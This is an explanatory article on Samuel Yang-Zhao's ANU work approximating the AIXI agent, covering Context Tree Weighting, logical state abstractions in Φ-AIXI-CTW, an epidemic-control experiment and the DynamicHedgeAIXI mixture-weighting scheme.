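# Samuel Yang-Zhao's practical approximations of the AIXI agent

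## AIXI and the first attempts to make it practical

Samuel Yang-Zhao is an artificial intelligence researcher whose work at the Australian National University (ANU) concerns AIXI, a mathematical definition of an optimal learning agent. No computer can run AIXI, so Yang-Zhao builds agents that approximate it. Yang-Zhao's main collaborators are Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, and Kee Siong Ng, who helped to build its first practical approximation. Ng's ANU staff page, *Kee Siong Ng*, lists Yang-Zhao as a research student. ML Anthology's page *Yang-Zhao, Samuel* lists four peer-reviewed papers. The earliest, written with Hutter and Sultan Javed Majeed in 2019, concerns the conditions under which temporal-difference learning, a method that corrects each prediction using the next one, settles on an answer. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022), written with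 Tianyu Wang and Ng, introduced the agent Φ-AIXI-CTW. Two papers followed in 2024, one with Ng and Hutter on the agent DynamicHedgeAIXI and one with Ng on privacy. The bibliography page *Samuel Yang-Zhao* adds preprints on filtering (2022) and on the social cost of agents (2024). Yang-Zhao was still a PhD student in December 2023, when Ng announced the DynamicHedgeAIXI paper in the blog post *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*.

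### The general problem and AIXI's answer

AIXI is a solution to the *general reinforcement learning* problem, in which an agent and an environment interact in cycles. In each cycle the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment returns a percept $x$, which consists of an observation $o$ and a numerical reward $r$. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can, using only its history $a_1o_1r_1a_2o_2r_2\ldots$ of past actions and percepts.

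Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that the agent can observe a current state that holds everything relevant to what comes next, but in the general problem the next percept may depend on the whole history. For example, a door might open only if the agent pulled a lever a thousand cycles earlier. An environment model $\rho$ therefore gives the probability of the next percept from the entire history and the latest action. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) require only that an action not affect earlier percepts.

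AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it considers every computable one. At time $t$, looking $m$ steps ahead, it chooses the action

$$a_t^*=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{x_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{x_{t+m}}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}\big]\sum_{\rho\in\mathcal{M}_U}2^{-K(\rho)}\,\rho(x_{1:t+m}\mid a_{1:t+m}).$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is a Bayesian mixture, a weighted average over $\mathcal{M}_U$, a class of models that includes all computable environments. It averages the probability that each environment $\rho$ assigns to the whole sequence of percepts $x_{1:t+m}$, given the actions. The weight $2^{-K(\rho)}$ favors simpler environments. $K(\rho)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\rho$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The equation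 needs no separate term for learning from experience, because the sequence includes past percepts as well as imagined future ones, and a model that gave low probability to what has already happened contributes almost nothing.

The square bracket is the total reward along one imagined future. The maximisations and sums to its left alternate. The agent picks its best action, averages over the percepts that might follow, then picks again, down to the horizon. This alternation is called expectimax search. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, although other agents can beat it in individual environments.

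Why should a mixture over so many wrong models predict well? Veness and colleagues give a proof, adapted from Hutter, that covers any Bayesian mixture $\xi$ over a class $\mathcal{M}$ with starting weights $w_\rho$. Write $\mu$ for the true environment and $h_k$ for the history up to and including the $k$-th action. Then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{x_k}\big(\mu(x_k\mid h_k)-\xi(x_k\mid h_k)\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\min_{\rho\in\mathcal{M}}\big\{-\ln w_\rho+D_{1:n}(\mu\,\|\,\rho)\big\}.$$

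The left side is the expected squared error of the mixture's predictions, summed over all $n$ cycles. The right side is the smallest value, over all models in the class, of the sum of two terms. The first is larger for models that started with less weight. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{1:n}$, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the truth. If the class contains the true environment, the divergence for that model is zero, and with AIXI's weights the bound becomes $K(\mu)\ln 2$, which does not grow with $n$. For an environment with a 1,000-bit program, the expected squared errors add up to at most 693 over an unlimited lifetime, which is an average of less than 0.0007 per cycle over a million cycles.

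The bound applies only to the actions the agent takes, so it guarantees nothing about actions the agent has never tried. The bound also implies that if a mixture keeps predicting badly, its class contains no good model. This can hardly happen to AIXI, but it can happen to an agent with a smaller, fixed class, and more data will not fix the problem. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, by Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, starts from this problem.

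AIXI's generality also makes it impossible to run. No program can calculate $K(\rho)$ in general, because finding the shortest program for something requires knowing which shorter candidates would ever finish, which is the halting problem. The search is also infeasible, even with a simple model in place of the mixture. An agent with four actions and sixteen possible percepts faces $64^8$ futures, about 280 trillion, when it looks eight steps ahead. Hutter had defined a computable relative, AIXI*tl*, which runs all programs up to a given length and running time in each cycle and picks the best output, but it had no practical use.

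Veness and colleagues took a different approach, which they called *direct approximation*. It keeps AIXI's two-part structure, a Bayesian mixture and a forward search, but replaces each part with an approximation that a computer can run. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, uses Context Tree Weighting (CTW) for the mixture and Monte Carlo Tree Search for the search.

### Prediction with Context Tree Weighting

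MC-AIXI-CTW encodes every action, observation and reward as a short binary string, and its model predicts each observation and reward one bit at a time. The history also includes the action bits, but the model doesn't have to predict them because the agent chooses them.

The individual models are *prediction suffix trees*. Each tree is followed from its root, branching on the most recent bit and then on earlier bits as needed, to a leaf that stores a probability that the next bit is 1. For example, a tree might assign this a probability of 0.1 if the last bit was 1, 0.3 if the last two bits were 10, and 0.5 if they were 00. Different branches can use different numbers of past bits, up to a maximum $D$.

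The leaves learn by counting. If a leaf has so far met $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, it gives the next bit a probability of being 1 equal to

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}.$$

The Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator starts at 1/2 and moves towards the observed frequency without ever reaching 0 or 1. After three zeros and no ones, it assigns probability 1/8 to the next bit being 1.

That leaves the shape of the tree. Nobody knows in advance how far back to look, and the number of shapes explodes: there are 677 trees of depth four or less and 458,330 of depth five or less, while the 2011 experiments used depths of 32 to 96. CTW, an algorithm from data compression that Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995, averages over all of them exactly, and it does so without listing them. It keeps one full tree with a pair of counts at every node, inner nodes included. Write $P_{kt}(n)$ for the probability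 that the KT estimator gives to all the bits that arrived at node $n$. At the maximum depth, the node's weighted probability $P_w(n)$ is simply $P_{kt}(n)$. Everywhere else

$$P_w(n)=\tfrac12P_{kt}(n)+\tfrac12P_w(n0)\,P_w(n1),$$

where $n0$ and $n1$ are the node's two children. Half the weight goes to the hypothesis that looking further back is useless here, and half to the hypothesis that it helps. Since the same split recurs at each node below, the value at the root equals the mixture over every tree up to depth $D$, and a new bit changes only the nodes on one path. The work per bit therefore grows in proportion to $D$, although the number of trees grows doubly exponentially. Larger trees also start with less weight, as they use up more of these halvings, and this takes the place of AIXI's $2^{-K}$.

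For example, if the maximum depth is one, there are only two trees, one that ignores the past and one that splits on the previous bit. Each starts with weight 1/2. The sequence is 010101, preceded by a 1.

The tree without a split has a single leaf, where the KT estimator assigns the six bits successive probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 3/8, 1/2 and 5/12, with a product of about 0.0049. The other tree sends each bit to the leaf for its predecessor. Because the bits alternate, the leaf for predecessor 1 receives 000 and the leaf for predecessor 0 receives 111. Each leaf assigns its three bits a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 = 0.3125, and the product for the two leaves is about 0.098. The root value is the average of 0.0049 and 0.098, or 0.051.

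After six bits, the second tree has given the data twenty times the probability that the first tree has, so it now holds 20/21 of the weight, about 95%. The first tree still gives a 50% probability that the next bit is 0, while the second gives 87.5%. The algorithm averages these predictions by weight instead of choosing one tree, which gives a probability of 86%.

The agent in the published tests refines this slightly by keeping a separate context tree for each bit of the percept, so each bit position has its own statistics.

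### Sampled planning and the 2011 experiments

For the search, Veness and colleagues adapted UCT, a form of Monte Carlo Tree Search that had done well in computer Go. Their version, ρUCT, samples possible futures instead of enumerating them. It builds a tree of hypothetical histories that starts from the present one. Each simulation walks down the existing tree, drawing percepts from the CTW mixture, until it reaches a history it has not yet tried. It adds that history to the tree, plays random actions from there to the horizon, and then updates the average reward of every node it passed through. On the way down it picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

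$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average return so far from taking $a$ after history $h$, and dividing by the horizon $m$ and the reward range $\beta-\alpha$ scales it to between 0 and 1. $T$ counts visits, so the second term favours actions the search has seldom tried, and the constant $C$ sets how strongly. The search tree grows deeper along promising branches than along poor ones. With enough simulations, the estimates converge to the true expectimax values for the model the search uses. The agent then acts, receives a real percept, updates its context trees and searches again.

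Veness and colleagues proved that the mixture predicts well in a broad class of environments where the next percept depends on a fixed number of recent cycles by a rule that never changes. If the trees are deep enough, the average squared prediction error after $t$ cycles shrinks roughly as $(\log t)/t$. They also argued that if, in addition, every mistake is reversible, the agent's average reward should approach the optimum, but they acknowledged that this argument was not fully rigorous.

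They tested the agent on eight small problems: two mazes, a 4×4 grid, tic-tac-toe, rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, a three-card poker game, and two versions of a puzzle in which the agent must listen for a tiger before opening a door. The agent began each one without knowing the rules. Given enough experience and search, it came close to optimal play on all eight, and it matched or beat two earlier general agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ. It needed 5,000 cycles of experience and a tenth of a second per action for the smaller maze, but five million cycles for poker, and 25,000 simulations, or 10.6 seconds, per action for the basic tiger puzzle.

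A control experiment suggests that most of these problems tested learning more than planning. It replaced ρUCT with a planner that uses random playouts to compare only the immediate actions, and kept the number of simulations the same. Scores on six of the eight problems barely changed. The main exception was the harder tiger puzzle, in which the agent must listen while seated and then stand up before it can open a door. The agent's average reward on that puzzle fell from 3.97 to −0.97.

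The largest test was a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only nearby walls, food and ghosts, a problem with about $10^{60}$ underlying states. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. These were good results for 2011, and the method has since become a standard baseline, but it did not become a general technology. Genewein and colleagues, a group that includes Hutter, still describe scalable practical algorithms as elusive. They compare AIXI with thermodynamics, which does not by itself explain how to build an engine.

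### Agents that drop one of AIXI's parts

Yang-Zhao's agents are direct approximations in the sense used in 2011. Two newer proposals leave out one of AIXI's parts, with arguments meant to show that little is lost.

In 2023 Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues defined Self-AIXI in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*. AIXI has to work out the best action at every future step. Self-AIXI instead predicts its own future actions, using a second Bayesian mixture, this time over policies (rules for choosing actions), and takes the present action that looks best given that prediction. Catt and colleagues proved that its expected performance converges to AIXI's. The proof assumes that the agent's own policy belongs to the class it mixes over, and it needs a further technical condition that they conjecture holds outside exotic cases. Their experiment only partly tests the idea, because the agent still ran Monte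 Carlo Tree Search and used self-prediction only to replace the random playouts. In single runs of 10,000 steps, this agent did clearly better than MC-AIXI-CTW on three problems (such as the larger maze, where it scored 1.08 against −1.0) and about equally well on two. Veness and colleagues had already tried something very similar in a preliminary experiment in 2011, with good results.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, go further with AIQI, which has no environment model. For each action it could take now, AIQI predicts its *return*, the discounted sum of its rewards over a fixed number of future steps. It picks the action with the highest predicted return, but occasionally acts at random. Kim and Lee proved that its performance eventually comes within any chosen margin of optimal, provided its class of predictors contains the correct one for its own behaviour. They also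 showed that a version of Self-AIXI with random exploration does not need an equivalent of Catt and colleagues' further condition, which Kim and Lee call unjustified. AIQI lacks one guarantee that AIXI has. If it learns from a history that another policy produced, it may learn the value of actions under that policy and keep choosing badly, even where AIXI would learn to act optimally. In tests on three of the 2011 problems, with eight runs each, AIQI earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time. Kim and Lee had reduced MC-AIXI-CTW's search to keep the runs short, using 40 simulations per action instead of 500 on the 4×4 grid. The comparison therefore holds only for small computing budgets.

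### The fixed window

Both experiments used Context Tree Weighting for prediction, at the same depths as in 2011, so neither addresses the main limit of MC-AIXI-CTW, which is that the model uses only the last $D$ bits of the history as context. In the Pacman test, the context was 96 bits long and one cycle took up 26 bits (2 for the action, 16 for the observation, 8 for the reward), so the agent predicted from fewer than four cycles of its past. Older cycles affected its predictions only through the counts.

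Deepening the tree is a poor remedy because each extra level can double the number of leaves, and each leaf has to gather its own statistics. A model that requires a large tree therefore also requires a prohibitive amount of experience. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. Many useful facts about a history, such as whether a quantity has been rising or whether some event has ever occurred, are also not contained in any short run of bits.

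Their paper sketches a way around this. A tree can branch on *predicates*, yes-or-no questions about the history as a whole, instead of the most recent bits, and the half-and-half weighting still works. In 2011 this was a page of suggestions for future work, and Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng built Φ-AIXI-CTW along these lines in 2022.

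## The 2022 agent: describing histories with logical predicates

Φ-AIXI-CTW replaces the window of recent bits with a list of answers. At each step it evaluates a set of predicates $p_1,\ldots,p_n$ on the whole history $h$ and treats the string of yes-or-no answers as its current state:

$$\phi(h)=(p_1(h),\ldots,p_n(h)),\qquad p_i(h)\in\{0,1\}.$$

The function $\phi$ is a state abstraction. The agent's predictions and plans depend on the history only through the state $\phi$ produces, so the predicates limit how well the agent can perform. Much of *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* is about how to write predicates and choose among them.

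### Writing the predicates

Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng write predicates in higher-order logic, a formal language in which functions can take other functions as arguments. This makes it easy to build complicated predicates by chaining simple functions. For example, one predicate in their epidemic experiment starts by computing the infection rate in a group of people. A second function sorts this rate into one of 32 equal ranges and writes the range's number as five bits. A third picks out one of the bits, and the last checks whether it is 1. If the leading bit is chosen, the predicate is true when the infection rate is in the upper half of its possible range. Changing the group or the bit gives a new predicate, so a few templates produce hundreds of them. Predicates can also use the agent's background knowledge, which is stored as a set of equations and rules.

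MC-AIXI-CTW's context is a special case, with predicates such as "is the most recent bit 1?" and "is the second most recent bit 1?". Other predicates can depend on more of the history than any fixed window covers. In Jackpot, one of the paper's test problems, a bet is likely to win only if the current step number is a multiple of some number on a hidden list. The observation is always the same, so the last $n$ symbols do not reveal how many steps have passed. The predicate "is the number of steps so far a multiple of 7?" gives the agent the information it needs in a single bit.

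### Scoring an abstraction

Every subset of the available predicates is a possible abstraction, so the agent needs some way to compare them. The paper starts from a criterion that Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, proposed for reducing a general problem to a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The criterion measures how briefly one could write down the agent's experience with the help of the abstraction. An outcome with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to write down, so predictable sequences have short codes. After $n$ steps the cost of $\phi$ is

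$$\mathrm{Cost}(\phi)=CL(s_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})+CL(r_{1:n}\mid s_{1:n},a_{1:n})+CL(\phi),$$

where $CL$ means code length. The first term covers the states, given the actions. The second covers the rewards, given the states and actions. The third covers the abstraction itself and favours simple ones.

Hutter included the code length of the states because the reward term alone has a degenerate solution. If every history counts as a new state, the rewards are easy to fit, but no state recurs, so the agent learns nothing it can reuse. If all histories share a single state, the state sequence takes no bits to encode, but the rewards are hard to predict. The sum is meant to balance these two extremes.

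Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng dropped the state term. They argue that it takes no account of reward, so it can outweigh the information that the agent needs. Their counterexample is an environment with two possible observations, in which actions have no effect. At each step the observation stays the same with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. Just after a switch the reward is 1 with probability 0.1, and at all other times it is 0. One abstraction records whether the observation has just switched. The other puts every history into a single state. In the long run, their costs in bits per step are:

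| Abstraction | States | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the observation just switched? | 0.47 | 0.047 | 0.517 |
| Single state | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Recording whether an event with a 10% chance occurred takes 0.47 bits on average. The informative abstraction uses this many bits at every step to encode its state, but uses them to encode the reward only in the tenth of steps that follow a switch. The useless abstraction uses no bits for states and an average of 0.08 bits per step for the reward, which arrives in 1% of steps. The full criterion therefore selects the useless abstraction, while reward code length alone would select the informative one.

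The problem arises because reward is rare. Even perfect prediction could shorten the reward code by only 0.08 bits per step here, far less than the length of the state code. The criterion works in one of Hutter's examples, where the last two observations determine which of four rewards the agent receives. There, the right abstraction shortens the reward code by two bits per step and adds one bit of state code. Hutter had already warned that coding the states probably penalises large state spaces too heavily, and suggested a version that averages over possible state sequences and codes only the rewards. In *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) kept the state term but gave it a small weight.

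Removing it altogether leaves only the third term to penalize an abstraction with an enormous number of states, even though such an abstraction can fit almost any past sequence of rewards. The agent also still has to predict its next state to plan, so unpredictable states make its planning somewhat worse. Φ-AIXI-CTW relies mostly on a separate selection step to keep the state space manageable.

### Selecting predicates with RF-BDD

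The selection method, RF-BDD, combines random subsets of predicates, as in a random forest, with binary decision diagrams (BDDs), a compact way to represent yes-or-no functions. It begins by asking where each reward is unusually likely. For a reward $r$, a state $s$ and an action $a$, it estimates the odds of $r$ from past experience and compares them with a threshold $D$:

$$F(s,a)=1\ \text{ if }\ \frac{p(r\mid s,a)}{p(\text{not } r\mid s,a)}>D,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

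An abstraction is *sharp* if every reward has at least one state and action that reach the threshold $D$. $D$ must be higher than the reward's overall odds, but these are low for a rare reward, so $D$ can be low too. A low $D$ stops the method from ignoring rare but important rewards. In the counterexample above, the odds of reward 1 are about 0.11 just after a switch and zero otherwise. With $D=0.1$, the function $F$ is 1 exactly when a switch has just occurred.

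The next step deletes predicates that make no difference to $F$. The paper illustrates this with a function of three variables that equals 1 exactly when $x_1$ and $x_3$ are both 1. A full tree that tests $x_1$, then $x_2$, then $x_3$ has eight leaves, which read 00000101 from left to right. If $x_1$ is 0, all four leaves are 0, so that half of the tree shrinks to a single 0. If $x_1$ is 1, the leaves are 01 whether $x_2$ is 0 or 1, so the reduction removes the test of $x_2$ and leaves a diagram that tests only $x_1$ and $x_3$. The paper proves that a reduced diagram contains no redundant predicates.

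RF-BDD does this for many small random subsets of predicates, and in the main epidemic runs it used 500 subsets of eight. It keeps the predicates that survive reduction in a large enough share of the subsets that included them. Yang-Zhao and his coauthors argue for random subsets on the grounds that the order of the tests can affect which predicates survive. For a fully specified function, however, the order changes only the size of the reduced diagram, since a variable stays in it under any order if the output ever depends on that variable. The amount of data is a better reason to use small subsets. Eight predicates give at most 256 states, which the agent can visit often enough to estimate the odds, whereas with more than a thousand predicates nearly every history would be its own state.

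The authors acknowledge that RF-BDD does not directly minimise the reward code length. Small subsets also make it hard to find predicates that are useful only in combination. The epidemic experiment started with 1,489 predicates. If it used 500 subsets in total, each predicate appeared in fewer than three on average, and any given pair had about a 1% chance of ever appearing together.

### Φ-BCTW and the condition on its guarantee

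The surviving predicates go into Φ-BCTW, a version of Context Tree Weighting in which the tree branches on the answers in the previous state and on the bits of the latest action. As before, each predicted bit has its own tree, but the bits now encode the next state and reward. The trees for later bits can also branch on the earlier ones. The half-and-half weighting is unchanged, so the Bayesian mixture can still be computed exactly and efficiently. Because Φ-BCTW uses only the previous state and latest action, the predicates have to capture any information needed from earlier in the history.

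The agent plans with ρUCT, as MC-AIXI-CTW does. Its short states recur, unlike full histories, so it can keep its search tree and value estimates for its whole life and needs far fewer simulations per step.

The paper adapts the earlier bound on mixtures to show that Φ-BCTW's reward predictions converge quickly to the truth if the predicates can express the true environment. Whether this condition holds depends on which predicates people write and which ones remain after RF-BDD discards most of them.

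In an October 2022 blog post, also titled *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, Ng wrote that the work extends the class of models to "essentially all (efficiently) computable functions". That is a fair description of the language, since a predicate can be any efficiently computable yes-or-no function of the history. In an actual run, however, the agent is less general, because it mixes only over trees built from a few dozen predicates, which it selects from a list that people prepared. Ng noted in the same sentence of the post that there is now a "highly non-trivial feature-selection problem", which the group solves heuristically.

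### Four small problems

Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng first tested the agent on four small problems, including Jackpot. In biased rock-paper-scissors, the opponent repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. In Taxi, the agent collects and delivers a passenger on a 2×5 grid. In Stop Heist, it watches a suspect who visits a bank. Each visit makes another more likely soon afterwards, and frequent visits make a robbery more likely. The agent loses 100 points for missing a robbery, earns 100 for stopping one, and loses 1 for a false alarm. For every problem except Taxi, the paper specifies a starting set of 1,000 predicates, some of them deliberately useless, such as the value of a random bit.

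The two baselines, U-Tree and PARSS, also build a state description out of predicates, but by growing a decision tree one split at a time. U-Tree, from 1996, splits a state when a statistical test finds a difference in the estimated future rewards. PARSS, from 2017, splits when the estimated values are far enough apart. Both had access to the same predicates as Φ-AIXI-CTW, which matched or beat them on all four problems. Both did well on Stop Heist, and U-Tree also did well on rock-paper-scissors, but neither did well on Jackpot or Taxi. This is probably because some problems require many predicates together, and a method that tests predicates individually can get stuck when none of them helps much alone. Yang-Zhao and colleagues gave this explanation for Taxi in 2023.

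The paper does not compare the agent with MC-AIXI-CTW, the agent it extends, or with deep reinforcement learning. The first comparison would have been easy on the small problems, since Veness and colleagues had already tested MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors. The closest evidence is from 2011, when Nguyen and colleagues tested an agent that picks a single abstraction using their weighted version of Hutter's criterion. It did better than U-Tree and was competitive with MC-AIXI-CTW, while using less time and memory. But its abstractions were trees over recent actions and observations, so the result does not show how much logical predicates help.

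### Controlling an epidemic

In the largest experiment, the agent had to control a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 links. The network comes from *Self-similar community structure in organisations* by Guimerà, Danon and colleagues, who built it from e-mails sent within a Spanish university in early 2002. They linked two people if each had written to the other, so the links record correspondence, not physical contact.

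Each person is susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, and recovered people can become susceptible again. A susceptible person with $k$ infectious neighbours becomes exposed in the next step with probability

$$\frac{1-(1-\beta)^k}{\omega},$$

where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $\omega$ is the person's immunity level, which is 1 before vaccination. The agent does not see who is infected. It sees only whether each person has tested positive, tested negative or not been tested.

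The agent has 11 actions. It can do nothing, quarantine the most central 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of people, or vaccinate one of five bands that each contain 20% of people. A person is central if many of the shortest paths between other people pass through them. Quarantine removes all of a person's links for one step and subtracts 1 point per person. Vaccination subtracts half a point per person and lasts for the rest of the episode, but a person's immunity can rise only twice. Each positive test subtracts $\lambda$ points, and ending the epidemic adds 2 points per person.

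The agent starts with considerable knowledge of its environment. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng give it the structure of the network and the form of the equations for infection and testing, but not the equations' parameters. They suggest that in reality the network might come from census data, phone records or contact-tracing apps. Using such data raises a privacy problem, which Yang-Zhao and Ng took up in a later paper.

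Both main runs used $\lambda = 10$ but differed in the strength of the vaccine. Two doses divided the risk of infection by 4 in the first run and by 20 in the second. RF-BDD kept 34 of the 1,489 predicates in the first run and 23 in the second. About half of these describe the infection rate or its latest change, although such predicates make up only 9% of the original list. RF-BDD also kept a few arbitrary sequences of past actions, which the authors take as a sign that the method is imperfect. It kept none of the predicates based on particle filtering, which estimates the hidden infections by simulation and tends to break down in problems this large. Yang-Zhao's later work on filtering addresses that weakness.

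With these predicates, the agent's average reward rose during training in both runs. When the authors repeated the two runs with 30 predicates chosen by an ordinary random forest, the average reward fell and the agent showed no recognisable policy. The authors think this was probably because the random forest had picked no predicates about the change in the infection rate. U-Tree and PARSS, which they tested with $\lambda=1$, did not improve.

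These comparisons appear to rest on single runs. The epidemic learning curves are moving averages over 5,000 steps of training. According to the checklist published with *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, the paper has no error bars and its code was not released. The random forest failed under both vaccine strengths, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but two runs per method are little evidence. In 2023 Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested a newer agent, made of several Φ-BCTW models, on the same kind of epidemic with five random seeds. It did far better than either U-Tree or PARSS. This result supports Φ-BCTW but not RF-BDD, because the experimenters supplied the useful predicates.

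The agent learned different policies in the two main runs. With the weaker vaccine, it quarantined almost all the time. In a sample episode from late in training, it quarantined at every step but one, and the epidemic ended quickly. The authors think this policy may be optimal. With the stronger vaccine, the agent vaccinated at almost every step and quarantined only at certain moments. It took longer to end the epidemic but earned more reward per step on average. In further runs with $\lambda=1$, where the penalty for a positive test is no larger than the penalty for quarantining one person, the agent intervened less. With the weaker vaccine, its choices in these runs looked almost random, although they earned more reward than random choices would.

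With the stronger vaccine, the agent never learned that vaccinating someone more than twice has no effect, so it kept vaccinating. Each wasted round loses the agent about 113 points, as much as 11 positive tests. The selected predicates mostly describe the current infection rate, and even the full list of 1,489 cannot isolate whether a group has already reached its maximum immunity. The agent therefore cannot always tell a useful vaccination from a useless one, and more training would not change that. The authors expect that better predicates would solve the problem, but Φ-AIXI-CTW cannot acquire them during a run because it fixes its predicates after the initial selection. DynamicHedgeAIXI removes this restriction.

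## The 2023 agent: adding new models while the agent runs

Yang-Zhao and colleagues let a human operator supply new knowledge while the agent runs, so that the agent isn't stuck with a fixed set of models that may all be wrong. They call this *dynamic knowledge injection*. The operator supplies new predicates, which form the basis of a new Φ-BCTW model that joins the mixture. Once the agent has as many models as its computer can handle, each new model replaces an older one.

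The hard part of adding a model is choosing its initial weight, because the existing weights reflect thousands of predictions and the new model has made none. If the weight is too small, the model has no influence for a long time, but too large a weight lets an untested model determine the agent's decisions.

### A starting weight for newcomers

The agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, sets its weights with a variant of Hedge, a standard algorithm for combining the forecasts of several experts. Here the experts are environment models, and each forecast is a probability distribution over the next reward. If a model gave probability $p$ to the reward that arrived, its loss for that step is $-\ln p$. Its weight is

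$$w_i=\nu_i\,e^{-\eta L_i},$$

where $L_i$ is its total loss so far, $\nu_i$ its starting weight and $\eta$ a learning rate. Yang-Zhao and colleagues set $\nu_i$ and $\eta$ to 1. The weight is then the product of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual rewards, which makes Hedge an exact Bayesian mixture. For example, if one model gave two successive rewards a probability of 0.8 each and another gave them 0.4 each, the weights are 0.64 and 0.16, or 80% and 20% of the total.

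Plain Hedge needs all its experts from the start. A *specialist* is an expert that may skip some rounds, and Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, studied how to combine such experts. The method treats an absent specialist as if it had made the same forecast as the mixture, so the two incur the same loss. Including this forecast doesn't change the mixture, because adding a copy of an average to the values being averaged leaves the average unchanged.

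Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, used this trick for experts that were not known in advance. Their algorithm, GrowingHedge, treats a new expert as a specialist that has been absent until now. With $\nu_i=\eta=1$, its starting weight is therefore $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the mixture's total loss so far. DynamicHedge, the version in Yang-Zhao's agent, keeps this rule and also allows models to be removed. Each model is used for one unbroken period and never returns after removal.

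The rule has a simple consequence. The probability that the mixture gives to a reward equals the total weight after that reward divided by the total weight before it. Multiplying these ratios over the whole run gives $e^{-L}$ on one side and, if there were $n$ models from the start, the current total weight divided by $n$ on the other. The total weight is therefore $n\,e^{-L}$. A newcomer with weight $e^{-L}$ gets a share of exactly

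$$\frac{e^{-L}}{n\,e^{-L}+e^{-L}}=\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

In the example above, the mixture gave the two rewards probabilities of 0.6 and 0.667, whose product is 0.4. A third model would start with a weight of 0.4. The other two models have weights of 0.64 and 0.16, so the third would have one third of the total weight.

Removing models changes this only a little. If the agent keeps ten models and always drops the one with the lowest weight, the $k$-th added model starts with a share between $1/(10+k)$ and $1/10$, so the twentieth starts with at least 3.3%.

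For comparison, Yang-Zhao and colleagues also built HedgeAIXI, in which a new model starts with the weight of the model it replaces. The replaced model is the one with the lowest weight, so the new model can start far behind. Suppose the replaced model's loss had exceeded that of the top-weighted model by 0.01 per step for 4,000 steps. The new model then starts with $e^{-40}$ times the top model's weight, and even if its loss is 0.01 lower per step, it needs another 4,000 steps to catch up. If it started with 1/11 of the total weight, it would need at most about 230 steps.

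Mourtada and Maillard also proved a limit on how much worse GrowingHedge can predict than any one expert. If all experts have the same $\nu_i$, its total loss from the time an expert arrives exceeds that expert's loss over the same period by at most $\ln M$, where $M$ is the number of experts so far. The bound still holds when other experts are removed, because removals only lower the total weight. For 30 models the excess is at most 3.4, which is the extra loss from once giving a reward a thirtieth of the probability that the model gave it. The bound holds for any sequence of rewards, even one that no model predicts well.

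The agent's constant learning rate of 1 is still debatable. The blog note *Approximating Solomonoff Induction* (2024), which the DynamicHedgeAIXI paper partly prompted, describes a rate of 1 as optimal when the true environment is among the models, but recommends a rate that falls over time when the true environment may not be among them. Dynamic knowledge injection is designed for the second case.

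### How the agent chooses an action

For each model $i$ and possible action $a$, the agent estimates $Q_i(h,a)$, the total reward that the model predicts up to a horizon $H$ if the agent takes $a$ now and then follows a policy suited to that model. Each model does this with its own Monte Carlo Tree Search, in its own state space. The agent then takes the action with the highest weighted average,

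$$a_t=\arg\max_a\sum_{i}\hat w_{t,i}\,Q_i(h,a),$$

where $\hat w_{t,i}$ is model $i$'s share of the total weight.

AIXI instead runs one search over the whole mixture, so its plans take into account that future percepts will shift the weights. It can therefore value an action for what it will reveal, and Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI balances exploring and exploiting implicitly. The formula for DynamicHedgeAIXI implies that the agent plans under each model separately, as if that model alone were true, so it assigns no value to an action that is useful only for telling the models apart.

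Suppose one of two doors hides a prize worth 10 points and the other hides a trap that loses 100. Two equally weighted models place the prize behind different doors. The agent can open a door, which ends the game, wait and lose 1 point, or lose 2 points to hear where the trap is. Under each model the prize's location is certain, so waiting and then opening the right door is worth 9 points, and listening first is worth 8. Opening either door now is worth −45 on average across the two models. DynamicHedgeAIXI therefore waits, but it learns nothing by waiting, so it faces the same choice again and keeps waiting. A search like AIXI's would listen, because only listening makes it safe to open a door.

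The same shortcut is well known in problems with a hidden state, where it is called QMDP. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) explains that QMDP values actions as if the agent will see the hidden state perfectly from the next step on, so any reduction in uncertainty is incidental. In DynamicHedgeAIXI, the identity of the right model corresponds to the hidden state. The agent compensates in its experiments by sometimes acting at random.

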